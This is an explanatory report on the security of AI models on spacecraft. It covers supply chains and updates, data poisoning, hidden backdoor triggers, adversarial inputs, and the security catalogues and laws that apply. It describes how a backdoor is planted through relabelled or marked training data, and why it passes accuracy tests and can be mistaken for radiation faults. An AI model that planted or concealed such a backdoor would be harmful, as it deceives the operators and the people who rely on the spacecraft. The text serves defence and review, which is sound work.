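# Supply-chain and software-update security for AI on spacecraft

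## What AI does on a spacecraft and how it is changed after launch

Onboard AI is a trained machine-learning model that runs on a spacecraft's own computers. It works alongside the flight software, which keeps the spacecraft pointed, powered and in contact with Earth. Programmers write flight software as explicit instructions that other programmers can read and check. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and a reviewer who opens the file finds no explanation of what each one does. Someone who alters the training data or the weights can therefore change what a spacecraft does without changing any of its readable code.

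The ground segment consists of the control centres, antennas, networks and build systems on Earth that serve the spacecraft. It usually supplies the AI model before launch and can often replace it by radio afterwards.

### The main uses

Earth-observation satellites collect more images than their radio links can carry, so operators use models to sort them in orbit. The European Space Agency's FSSCat mission flew Φ-sat-1, which filtered out cloud-covered images before the satellite transmitted its data, as Weber and Franke note in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (2024). Ubotica, an Irish company, had put its AI chips on ten missions by January 2026, according to IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* (2026), and its software also detects ships. Errors in a filter like Φ-sat-1's are hard to notice because no one on the ground sees the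 images it discards.

Health-monitoring models search telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground about its own condition, for early signs of a fault. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as advisory tools for human operators and adds that published results often overstate their performance. In a modest example from orbit, a language model on Google's Project Suncatcher satellite wrote reports on the technical status of the payload, according to Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026).

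For planning, Weber and Franke cite MEXAR2, a tool that supports the Mars Express mission, and a scheduler that NASA developed to run on board the Mars 2020 rover. MEXAR2 uses constraint programming, which searches for a plan that satisfies rules written by people. It has no weights learned from examples, so nobody can corrupt it through training data, although tampered code or false planning inputs could still mislead it. Because "AI" can mean either this kind of program or one with learned weights, a reviewer has to ask which kind a supplier is offering.

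AI acts most directly on a spacecraft's hardware in guidance and control. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, has flown a neural network that turns the satellite to a commanded orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the first successful demonstration of an AI attitude controller in orbit; in an earlier attempt on the European satellite OPS-SAT, full closed-loop control did not get beyond simulation and ground tests. In August 2026, the companies Shield AI and Sedaro announced that they had validated an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low orbit, according to SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026).

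### Models on the ground that shape commands

AI models that run on the ground can also influence a spacecraft. Shigol and colleagues place most machine learning for mission planning and collision avoidance in the ground segment, where its results inform the commands that controllers send up. Similarly, when a satellite detects a suspicious vessel, Ubotica's ground software works out which other sensor to use next.

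Models on the ground and models onboard need different defences. Engineers can inspect a ground model, run it on ample hardware and replace it within the hour, and a person often reads its recommendation before anything happens. But if that person accepts a bad recommendation, it becomes a properly authorised command, and the spacecraft has no basis for rejecting it. An onboard model may act with nobody watching, though its designers can limit it to one narrow output, such as a cloud mask or a wheel torque.

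### What was flying in late 2026

Much of the AI known to have run on spacecraft consists of small image models. By February 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had run nine image-analysis programs, some of them neural networks, on the satellite ION SCV-004, according to workshop slides from NASA JPL (2025). The slides also describe plans for a project called FAME to involve more than 50 spacecraft from several providers. One of those providers, Loft Orbital (2026), announced in June 2026 that it would host JPL's AI software on its satellites for FAME.

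Some satellites also run language models. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports that on April 16 a satellite ran Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind, entirely on board to classify scenes and describe them in text. The paper describes this as the first vision-language model (a model that takes pictures and words as input) known to have worked in orbit. Human Progress' *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, quoting TechCrunch, describes an April test of Gemma 3 on Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9, in which JPL software located areas of interest from plain-language requests. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same flight, since the month, the model and the claim to be first all match.

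Computing satellites carry data-centre chips to test whether such hardware works in space. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and trained a small model on it in orbit, as Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports. Google's Suncatcher prototype followed on October 1, 2026, with four of Google's own TPU chips, and on October 30 Google announced the prototype's first reply from orbit, a haiku by the Gemma 4 model. Starcloud's flight contradicts the claim in ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026) that Google's was the first data-centre-class AI chip to operate in space. Google's own claim, as Mediasat reports it, covers only TPUs. Press accounts also disagree about the model. Scripps News, at launch, expected Gemini, while Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*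 says that Google installed Gemma 4 before the flight. A security reviewer would need a file name and version number to identify the model.

### One model from training to orbit

LeLaR, the InnoCube controller, is small enough to follow from start to finish. Its development began without recorded flight data. The Würzburg team built a simulated satellite from component specifications, design drawings and laboratory measurements, and took its orbit from CelesTrak, an outside data provider. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis so that the network would not depend on one exact set of values.

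The network was trained in a simulation by reinforcement learning. During training, the network outputs actions, a formula called the reward function scores the results, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. Whoever writes the reward function or builds the simulation therefore defines good behaviour. The finished network takes 39 numbers as input, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the speed of the reaction wheels (spinning masses that turn the satellite by turning the other way). Once a second it outputs three torques, one for each wheel.

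Engineers then have to convert the network to fit the onboard processor, in this case a microcontroller running at 40 megahertz with 256 kilobytes of working memory. Conversion commonly includes quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and power. This is especially important for larger models. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language* (2026) describes custom quantisation that helped a model of about 3.8 billion weights answer in under two seconds, within a power budget of about 15 watts. Conversion also produces a new file, and the training team's tests of the original apply to it only if someone has shown that the two versions behave alike.

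The team kept changing InnoCube's AI model after the satellite reached orbit in January 2025. At first they could test it only by live control during a pass, the period in which a ground station can communicate with the spacecraft. InnoCube's passes last about 12 minutes at most. The tests showed that the part of the network that drives the wheels performed well enough alone, and the safety rules had also changed. The researchers therefore fine-tuned that part (trained it further) and flew the result. A separate onboard program called the Safety Cage compares telemetry with fixed limits and switches the AI controller off if the satellite goes outside them.

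Two groups at one university, one for AI and one for aerospace computing, carried out all these steps for LeLaR and could ask each other what had changed. The supply chain for YAM-9 is longer, with Google DeepMind supplying the model, JPL the software around it, and Loft Orbital the satellite. The people who put Gemma 3 into orbit therefore had to rely on its training without verifying it.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and deceptive inputs

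Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning simply makes a model worse, which ordinary accuracy tests have a fair chance of showing. A backdoor is harder to detect because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Weber and Franke describe an attack on a malware detector in which the attackers manipulated its training data so that it passed any malicious file containing a certain string of text. On a satellite, the equivalent might be an image filter that works normally until a certain pattern appears in the scene. Someone with access to the training program or the weights can also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoning the data.

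An attacker can also fool a model without tampering with it, by giving it a specially crafted input called an adversarial example. Sensor spoofing, which feeds false measurements to the spacecraft, belongs to the same category. Weber and Franke cite a demonstration named Firefly that deceived automatic forest-fire detection this way.

A backdoored model and a clean model given deceptive input can look the same to ground controllers, since in both cases a strange input produces a wrong output, but the remedies differ. Replacing a backdoored model with a clean one removes the problem. If the original model was already clean, its replacement may make the same error on the same deceptive input. Records of where the training data came from help against backdoors but not against spoofed sensors.

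Weber and Franke judge a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because the agency or company that flew the mission holds the historic telemetry and images. For the large bodies of text that train language models, they point to professional hackers and state-sponsored groups, since that text usually comes from outside. These are expert judgements, not based on incident counts. They suggest that moving from small, purpose-built classifiers to general language models increases the number of people who could interfere.

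### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is one of two cryptographic tools commonly used when a file passes from one organisation to another. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing even one weight among a billion changes the fingerprint, so a receiver who already has the correct hash can check whether the file arrived intact. The hash does not identify who made the file, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat the check.

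The sender of a file can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key's owner approved that exact file. A spacecraft can carry the public key and reject any file that fails the check. However, a signature cannot establish that the approved file is good. If a supplier trains a model on poisoned data and signs it in good faith, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

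### What launch takes away

David Rijlaarsdam of Ubotica told IO+ that engineers cannot easily reach a device in orbit to fix it. The distance also limits how they can investigate a suspect computer. On Earth, an analyst can remove the computer's memory and read it with trusted equipment, but a satellite operator has to request a copy from the suspect computer itself and can examine only what it transmits.

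According to *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a low-orbit satellite also has only a few contacts a day with any one ground station, each lasting up to about ten minutes, and radio links on small satellites typically carry 30 to 100 megabits per second. Uplinks are commonly much slower than the links that bring images down. At an illustrative uplink speed of 1 megabit per second, a ten-minute pass carries 75 megabytes. A model with 3.8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, is 1.9 gigabytes and would take about 25 passes, or roughly a week, to upload. A 256-kilobyte controller would take about two seconds.

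Because of that arithmetic, *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) treats retraining and multi-gigabyte weight updates after launch as impractical. The study assumes that engineers freeze the weights before launch and then adapt the model only through prompts, the written instructions it receives. Whether larger updates are practical depends on the spacecraft, however. A satellite able to receive 30 megabits per second could take in the same 1.9 gigabytes in under nine minutes. Freezing the weights also leaves the model open to tampering through its prompts, whose wording changed the results considerably in the study's own tests. Even a prompt of a few lines therefore deserves the same control as a software update.

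Some missions need to change their models after launch. Lin and colleagues point out that a fixed model cannot adapt to seasonal changes in land cover, or to faults that differ from one satellite to the next. Some operators will want to replace models regularly, and a few may retrain them in orbit.

Electrical power is also limited. A small satellite typically has 10 to 50 watts for its computing payload, according to Lin and colleagues, and spends about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on battery power. The Suncatcher prototype can power only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes according to Business Today and about 15 according to Scripps News. Running a second model to check the first, or thoroughly scanning the stored weights, uses power that the mission also needs.

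Radiation can make a backdoor harder to detect because both can cause brief faults. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) explains that particles striking a chip can flip a stored bit, crash a program or corrupt a result without any alarm. Google exposed its chips to a proton beam before the Suncatcher flight and found that a restart usually cleared the flipped bits. An operator who sees one odd output, restarts the computer and finds everything normal will reasonably blame radiation, but the same sequence would follow if a backdoor had been activated and its trigger had since passed out of view. Comparing the hash of the stored weights with the approved value can reveal lasting damage, but the hashes will match if the backdoor was already in the approved file.

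Updating a model can also become harder as a satellite ages. Suncatcher's prototype has a planned working life of about a year and could stay in orbit for six. ENISA's *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists legacy systems among the main problems of commercial satellites. A supplier may close, or stop supporting the tool that converted the model, while the satellite still works. If the operator did not collect the training data, build tools and original weights at delivery, it may be impossible to rebuild the model later.

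How much of this an operator can repair depends on which parts can be changed over the radio link. That varies by design, but the usual division is as follows.

| Part | Replaceable by radio? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, settings and alarm thresholds | Yes | Small enough to change quickly, and so to change wrongly |
| Weights of a small model | Usually | The new version has to fit the old processor and memory |
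| Weights of a multi-gigabyte model | Sometimes | Uplink speed, storage and the number of passes |
| Flight software and applications | Usually, if the designers provided for it | A failed update can cost contact with the spacecraft |
| First start-up code and any keys fixed in it | Often not | Designers commonly put it in memory that nobody can rewrite |
| Processor, memory chips, sensors and antennas | No | Fixed at launch |

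The upper rows depend on the lower ones. If the start-up code accepts unsigned software at launch, it may do so for the whole mission, however carefully the operator handles later models.

### The public record

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly documented a backdoored model operating on a spacecraft in orbit. The known cases don't involve tampered models. ENISA, for example, describes the 2022 attack on the satellite operator Viasat, which shut down tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and a 2023 exercise in which the United States government invited hackers to attack a satellite in orbit. In their threat catalogue, Shigol and colleagues note that attacks on communications have occurred in real conflicts, but they make no such comment about backdoors.

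Spacecraft may well never have carried a backdoored AI model. Few models have flown, most of the uses that Shigol and colleagues review are still in simulation or on test beds, and jamming a signal is far easier than corrupting a training set years in advance. But the record would look much the same if one or two backdoored models had flown. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, which might happen once in a mission or never. If it activated, the operator could readily attribute the fault to radiation and could not examine the hardware. Companies and military operators also have commercial and security reasons not to disclose an incident.

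Even a careful investigator might have had no category to record an attack on a spacecraft's AI under. In 2024 Weber and Franke found no AI-specific techniques in two widely used catalogues of attack methods, MITRE's ATT&CK and the European Space Agency's SPACE-SHIELD. A third, the Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA, did list poisoned training data. A reviewer can fairly argue from the lack of recorded cases that such attacks are not common, but it is almost no evidence about whether a particular model is clean.

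## Deciding what to protect and which requirements apply

A review of onboard AI starts with a list of everything that helped to produce the model or could change it later. The list should include the training data and its labels, the model weights, any simulator, the training code and the outside libraries it calls, the tool that converts the model for the onboard processor, the test data, the prompts and alarm settings, and the supplier of each. For InnoCube's attitude controller, it would include the reward function and the orbit data from CelesTrak, although neither flew on the satellite.

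Next to each item, the reviewer lists everyone with the technical ability to change it, not only the people whose job it is. An image archive may have one official curator and a dozen people with administrator passwords, some employed by the company that hosts it. Weber and Franke consider eight sources of risk, and two of them, human error and environmental factors such as a failing sensor, involve no attacker. Both belong in the review, because a batch of mislabelled images does the same damage whether or not somebody intended it.

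For a bought product, the buyer may not know who can change it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out that flight-software developers often use commercial components whose code they cannot see, and they may not learn how the supplier trained a model inside one. Writing "unknown" on the list is better than guessing, because the buyer can then see what to ask for before signing a contract.

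The reviewer then assesses separately what the worst change to each item would do and whether anyone would notice. A corrupted attitude controller could do serious harm, but telemetry would show the satellite turning the wrong way. A corrupted image filter might do less harm on any one day but continue unnoticed for years.

The last step is to write requirements that an engineer can test, which rules out "the model shall be secure". One testable requirement is "the satellite shall reject any weights file without a valid signature", which an engineer can check by sending an unsigned file to a copy of the onboard computer.

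### The SPARTA matrix

Teams use catalogues of attacks because few could think of every relevant one themselves. The best known for spacecraft is SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), introduced in 2022 by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. It sorts attacks into tactics (an attacker's goals) and techniques (ways of reaching them). Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Version 3.2, released on March 11, 2026, has nine tactics and more than 85 techniques. It appears to be the latest version, since SPARTA's two entries on poisoned training data still carried that date in late 2026.

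The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide* describes a procedure much like the one above. Engineers list every element of the system in all phases of the mission, decide which techniques apply to each, and look for gaps in the design. For each gap, they choose countermeasures, many of which come with sample requirements that a buyer can adapt for a contract.

Nearly every technique has three risk scores, one each for spacecraft of high, medium and low criticality. To produce a score, the corporation rates the attack's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and looks up the matching cell in a five-by-five grid taken from NASA guidance. Scores of 1 to 10 count as low, 11 to 19 as medium and 20 to 25 as high. The scores are not impact multiplied by likelihood, since poisoned training data on a highly critical spacecraft scores 14, and no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 14. The scores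 are safer to read as a rough ranking, because a 20 may not mean twice the risk of a 10.

The Aerospace Corporation's two entries on poisoned data cover different purposes. *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), scored 14, 9 and 9, covers poisoning that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears, and describes how a team could send such a model to the spacecraft as a routine update. *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), scored 18, 15 and 11, covers poisoning an intrusion-detection model so that it classifies an attacker's behaviour as normal. A third entry, on the software supply chain, covers one way an attacker might first get in, so a reviewer of a bought model should read all three.

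Neither poisoning entry reaches the high band. One worked example in *SPARTA Countermeasure Utilization & Prioritization* (Bailey, 2025) narrows the matrix to techniques that score between 21 and 25, so a team that copied this filter would drop poisoned training data from its review. The scores are meant as a starting point, however, and a mission whose main product comes from a model has good reason to raise the impact rating.

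The likelihood ratings are based on little evidence. The Aerospace Corporation acknowledges that most SPARTA techniques are hypothetical or come from simulations and laboratory tests, partly because many spacecraft cannot detect such attacks.

Version 3.2 also ranks the countermeasures, which were previously "essentially a flat list" (New Space Economy, *SPARTA Countermeasures*, 2026). The ranking combines cost, feasibility and efficacy. Efficacy depends on how many techniques a countermeasure addresses and how high those techniques score. Tier 1 countermeasures are for every mission to consider, Tier 2 for missions whose risks justify them, and Tier 3 for high-risk missions with the money and technology to implement them. Bailey calls the ranking an alpha version and its scores notional.

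For AI, the ranking needs adjusting by hand. Bailey's top five measures for developers are static testing (examining code without running it), a list of common weaknesses, a coding standard, source control and security of the development environment. The first three apply to code that people write and would not detect a backdoor in a weights file. The other two help if the team keeps its datasets and weights under the same controls as its code. Bailey's recommended measures for the spacecraft itself include limits on what each program may do and secure boot, which allows only software with a valid signature to run at start-up.

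Neither of Bailey's lists includes Machine Learning Data Integrity, the SPARTA countermeasure written for poisoned data, possibly because the scoring method gives higher scores to measures that address many techniques. A mission that uses onboard AI should add it anyway. The measure includes controls on who can change the training data, checks for suspicious samples before training, and trusted copies of the data and the model. Cleaning up after poisoning is harder, as the Aerospace Corporation warns, and may miss some of the behaviours that the poisoning changed.

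### The 2024 criticism and SPARTA's response

Thummala and colleagues, at Cornell University and the University of North Carolina, argued in 2024 that SPARTA did not prepare engineers for attacks on AI. They proposed six parameters for judging how exposed a spacecraft's model is:

- **Mission objectives and context.** A rocket that lands on a ship by camera has more to fear from altered deck markings than from theft of its training data.
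- **Limited resources.** A small model may be easier to fool than a large one, and an attacker can drain the battery by making it do needless work.
- **How and where the model learns.** If engineers load a finished model before launch, an attacker can corrupt it on the ground without ever reaching the radio link. A model that trains in orbit can take in bad data there, or a poisoned update from another satellite.
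- **Storage.** Large models usually sit on solid-state drives, which software can rewrite often. Small settings, such as decision thresholds, may sit in a separate memory chip.
- **Access to the command computer.** An attacker who can write to it can replace or delete the model, and has little need for subtle tricks.
- **Exposure of the model.** Outsiders may be able to query the model, or to practise on a similar one.

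These questions are useful for each item on the reviewer's list, but they come from reasoning about how spacecraft work. Thummala and colleagues did not measure how much each one matters.

Two simulated attacks used NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source framework for flight software, and OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI alongside it. The first targeted a model that predicted one component of a spacecraft's velocity, trained on data from a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Malware changed a training setting and retrained the model, which raised the model's average squared error from about zero to more than 10²⁵.

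The researchers call this poisoning, but they changed a training setting, not the training data. The model also failed without any malware when they chose a poor value for the same setting. An error that large would show up in the simplest acceptance test, so the experiment is weak evidence about hidden backdoors. It is still a reason to list training settings in the inventory and record who can change them.

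The second attack used film from the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars and a model that recognises craters. Malware added random noise to each frame before it reached the model, which then failed to identify the craters. The study shows example frames but gives no overall error rate. In a real attack, the malware would already have to be running on the software bus, the internal message service through which flight-software applications exchange data, and an attacker with that much access could attack in many other ways. Checking the model's weights offers no protection if another program can alter the images first.

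Thummala and colleagues wrote that SPARTA treated attacks on AI only as a way to avoid detection, did not separate training on the ground from training in orbit, did not explain which design choices raise the risk, and offered generic countermeasures. The first criticism was too strong even when they made it. They cited only the entry on blinding intruder detection, but the Aerospace Corporation's original wording of the other poisoning entry, created on the same day in October 2022, already described triggers and backdoor access to a model.

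SPARTA's revisions since then address part of the criticism. The revised entry on misbehaving models covers onboard image classification, lists places where poisoning could happen, such as science archives and simulated scenes, and mentions triggers in images, telemetry and radio signals. The countermeasure for training data is now specific enough to turn into requirements. But both entries are still written for models that a team trains and then sends up. Neither treats learning in orbit separately or explains which design choices make a spacecraft more vulnerable. They also leave out the attack that Thummala and colleagues considered most important, changing a physical object's appearance to fool an unpoisoned model. SPARTA's closest entry to that attack is the one on spoofed sensor data.

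### The European catalogues

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the Catalogue of Security Risks for AI Applications in Space. Its public summary, *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), describes nine common risks, suggests mitigations and links each risk to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, the software-security group OWASP and the data company Snowflake. The summary is teaching material, also intended for fields such as medicine and aviation, so a reviewer would have to turn its advice into tests. ESA limits the full catalogue to registered users from its member states, so an American supplier may be unable to read it. A European customer that cites the catalogue should therefore copy the relevant requirements into the contract.

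Weber and Franke's analysis is publicly available and more specific. It matches 16 risks and 22 controls to six uses of AI, including image classification and telemetry. One control is to store hashes of the training data where the people who manage the data cannot access them, and to check the data against them before training starts. Another is to review any base model taken from elsewhere.

ENISA's 2025 report covers commercial satellites in general, from development to disposal. It lists supply chains and off-the-shelf components among the industry's main problems, and recommends testing and hardening such components before and after they enter service. It also lists onboard intelligence among the trends that make satellites easier to attack. However, its three worked scenarios concern social engineering, malicious code on the onboard computer and network intrusion. These can help a reviewer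 assess the systems around a model, but the reviewer would need SPARTA or the ESA catalogue to assess the model itself.

### A satellite that reports fires

Suppose a satellite photographs forests in visible and infrared light. An onboard model, fine-tuned from a purchased model, checks the images for fires and sends short alerts to the ground. Operators download only a few full images. The table shows part of the reviewer's list for this mission.

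| Asset | Who can alter it | Consequence | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and fire labels | Archive staff, data provider, labelling contractor | The model learns to ignore some fires | Compare with separately held hashes before training; have a second person review a sample of labels |
| Bought model | Its supplier, or anyone who controls the download site | A hidden trigger suppresses alerts | Record source, version and hash; test for triggers before upload |
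| Conversion tool | Toolmaker, build engineer | The model in orbit differs from the one the team tested | Repeat the acceptance tests on the converted file |
| Alarm threshold | Operators with command rights | One short command hides real fires | Require two approvals; replay known fire images after each change |
| Camera calibration | Camera supplier, operators | Hot ground looks cool, or the reverse | Compare readings with a site of known temperature |
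| Alerts and images after transmission | Anyone able to send false signals to the ground station | False or missing fires, though the satellite is working properly | Verify that data came from the satellite; compare several ground stations |

The Firefly demonstration is a precedent for the last row. Weber and Franke describe how researchers used affordable equipment to send a ground station altered versions of light measurements from NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites. Such changes can make NASA's fire-mapping service miss real fires or report fires that do not exist. The researchers did not have to tamper with either satellite, so no check on a model or its weights would have stopped them.

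Missed fires are the hardest consequence to detect, for the same reason as a cloud filter's errors. Operators could require the satellite to send down a random sample of images in which the model found no fire. That would reveal a general fault, but the sample would probably miss a backdoor that acts only in rare scenes. Comparing the alerts with fires reported by other satellites and ground crews is more likely to reveal the backdoor, because every check involves a real fire.

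Weber and Franke advise against releasing a model's confidence scores, because some attacks that copy a model through repeated queries needed up to 100 times as many queries without the scores. This recommendation fits this mission poorly, because outsiders can't query the satellite's model and a gradual fall in its confidence might be the operators' first sign of trouble. A sensible compromise is to send the scores to the operators and leave them out of the public alerts.

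How strict the checks should be depends on who uses the alerts. If fire services treat the satellite as a second opinion, the mission might be rated medium criticality, where SPARTA gives poisoned training data a score of 9. If a remote region has no other warning system, the score of 14 is a better starting point. Years after launch, a new customer could move the satellite from one case to the other, so the operator should repeat the assessment whenever the use changes.

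### Law

No catalogue is binding by itself. According to ENISA, cybersecurity law in Europe now treats space as an essential sector, with strict requirements from January 2025. The main law, the NIS2 directive, applies through national legislation to operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services. It requires them to manage risks, including those from suppliers, but sets no test for an AI model.

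The EU's AI Act addresses models directly. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, developers of those systems will have to guard against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained models and deceptive inputs. A model that only reports fires probably isn't high-risk, but software that uses its reports to decide where to send fire crews first could be, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems for dispatching emergency services.

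The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would require satellite operators to manage cyber risks throughout a mission, and would also apply to foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. As of late 2026 it is still a proposal and not binding. It would take effect in 2030, when satellites now being designed may be in orbit, so their operators have reason to follow it.

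In the United States, the rules depend on the customer. National security systems must follow the instruction CNSSI 1253, which selects security controls from a general government list. According to Bailey, it selects 536 controls for a typical spacecraft. An Aerospace Corporation report proposed 393 instead, keeping 286 of those and adding 107 that suit spacecraft better.

Meeting the controls on paper doesn't guarantee protection. Bailey notes that 47 of the required controls together imply an onboard intrusion detection system, yet current spacecraft generally don't have one. He blames this mainly on poor interpretation of the controls. The same could happen with AI. SPARTA links its countermeasure for training data to general controls on access, storage and integrity, and a supplier could claim to meet all of them without examining a training set.

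CNSSI 1253 does not apply to commercial operators with no national security role. They still need a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission and, if they image the Earth, a licence from the Department of Commerce. They must meet any security conditions attached to either licence.

### Contract terms and advice

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes standards that become binding when a customer includes them in a contract. Its standard on security in space systems, ECSS-E-ST-80C, dates from July 2024 and covers a mission's whole life. An ECSS handbook explains how to develop and qualify machine learning for space. Handbooks only give guidance, so a customer who wants a supplier to follow a particular step must make that step a contract requirement.

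SPARTA, the ESA catalogue, ENISA's report and NASA's *Best Practices Guide* for space security are all advisory. Allied governments' March 2026 guidance on low-orbit satellite communications is also advisory, and is more relevant to the links that carry a model than to the model itself. According to Thummala and colleagues, NIST's 2023 introduction to cybersecurity for commercial satellites does not mention attacks on machine learning.

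Of these documents, only the AI Act, the ECSS handbook, SPARTA and the ESA catalogue cover AI models in any depth. As of late 2026, none of them places a general legal duty on satellite operators to check a model for tampering. For most missions, that duty will exist only if the customer writes it into the contract.

Bailey shows that a single government control on checking the start-up process can expand into 16 separate design requirements, so wording matters. A contract for onboard AI should state that "software" includes weights, training data, prompts and conversion tools, and should require the supplier to report changes to any of them. Without that definition, a supplier could retrain the model, deliver new weights and still report that the software has not changed.

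## Checking the data used for training and retraining

A contract that counts training data as part of the software gives the customer a right to examine that data. The customer should do so, because the usual test of a finished model, which measures its accuracy on unseen data, can miss a backdoor completely.

### How a few altered examples teach a hidden rule

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors across all the examples. Suppose a cloud filter trains on 10,000 satellite images, and someone has put the same small mark on 100 of them and labelled all 100 "cloud". The training program cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones. The model can learn what clouds look like from the 9,900 ordinary images and learn from the other 100 that the mark also means cloud. The ordinary images never contain the mark, so they don't contradict this extra rule.

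The engineers then test the model on images they held back from training. None contains the mark, so the hidden rule stays inactive and the model scores as well as a clean one. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), poisoned image classifiers correctly classified 92 to 93 per cent of the ordinary test images, the same as classifiers trained on clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) makes the theoretical point that a backdoored model can have a low error rate on both its poisoned training set and clean test data, so neither error rate reveals the backdoor.

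Telemetry can carry a hidden rule too, even though nobody labels it. A forecasting model predicts the next measurements from recent ones, so the correct answer for each training example is the telemetry that followed. In *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) describe forecasting models they poisoned for a competition linked to an ESA-funded project. They added a short pattern to real telemetry from an ESA mission so that each model learned to expect the pattern to repeat. When the pattern appears, the model forecasts a disturbance that will not occur. Kotowski and colleagues warn that such errors could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state that keeps it powered and reachable while operators investigate.

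### Where the data comes from and who could change it

Most image models start from public archives. Researchers often use UC Merced, with 2,100 aerial images from the US Geological Survey, and AID, with 10,000 images from Google Earth. Each collection has passed through the organisation that took or published the images, the university group that selected and labelled them, and the website hosting the copy that an engineer downloads. Anyone with write access to that copy can alter it, but because the archives are public, defenders can compare it with copies that other people hold.

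Outside companies often label the training images, and their staff could plant a backdoor without altering any image. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor planted in an image classifier through false labels alone. Restricting a contractor to read-only access to the images therefore doesn't prevent this attack.

For simulated data, the team should list the people who can edit the simulator. For a controller like InnoCube's, the simulator generates experience during training, so there may be no finished dataset to inspect. The team can instead protect the simulator's code and settings, and record its random seeds so that others can reproduce a run. A generative model that produces artificial training images is also a trained model and could have its own backdoor. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) is about this threat.

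Stored telemetry usually exists only in the archive of the mission that produced it, so there may be no independent copy unless the ground station keeps its original recordings. Kotowski and colleagues list two ways to alter the data: changing it on the servers or intercepting it on the way there. The list of people with access should therefore include ground-station contractors.

Data that a satellite gathers and learns from in orbit is the hardest to check, because it may never reach the ground. An outsider can influence it by changing what the sensors measure, without access to any computer. Nobody is on board to label the images, so the labels have to come from another program or sensor, whose mistakes end up in the training data. The radiation faults that Wang describes can also corrupt the stored data.

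### Why regular retraining adds risk

A model that never changes needs only one thorough check of its data, but many spacecraft models will need updating. Kotowski and colleagues point out that every round of fine-tuning is another chance to poison the model. Even a small risk in each round can build up. If an operator retrained monthly for five years, and an attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting bad data into each round, the chance of at least one success would be about 45 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only an assumption.

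Fine-tuning also starts from the previous version's weights, which means a backdoor introduced in one round may persist through later rounds even if their data is clean. An engineer who checks only the newest batch will miss it, so the records have to cover every round back to the original model.

Shigol and colleagues assessed five satellite uses of machine learning and found poisoning among the main threats in all five. One form of poisoning had an average risk score of 8.42 across four of those uses. The scores combine published attack results with the researchers' own estimates of how easily an attacker could reach each part of a satellite system. They are a reason to examine retraining early in a review, but they do not measure how often poisoning happens.

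### Experiments on satellite images

The first backdoor study on satellite images, according to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), used UC Merced and a collection of road-quality images. Its trigger was an easily noticed white square. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi compared that square with a barely visible pattern spread across the image. They trained on half of each collection, altered 30 per cent of the training images and gave them false labels. The table shows the results for ResNet18, a common image classifier.

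| Training data | UC Merced: correct on ordinary images | UC Merced: wrong when trigger present | AID: correct on ordinary images | AID: wrong when trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Faint pattern | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

On UC Merced, the white square lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 12 percentage points, which an acceptance test would probably show. The faint pattern lowered it by about 2 points, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance. Results were less consistent for models that label every pixel, as a land-cover map requires. A faint pattern caused errors in about 85 to 90 per cent of pixels, but in some cases it also lowered the ordinary score by 15 points or more.

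The experiment is good evidence that a trigger can be nearly invisible in a satellite image and still work. It provides little evidence about small amounts of poison, because 30 per cent is a very large share. A reviewer who checked the labels of ten random training images would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one false label. Dräger and colleagues did not report results at 1 per cent, which would be a more realistic test of a mission's defences.

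### Smaller shares

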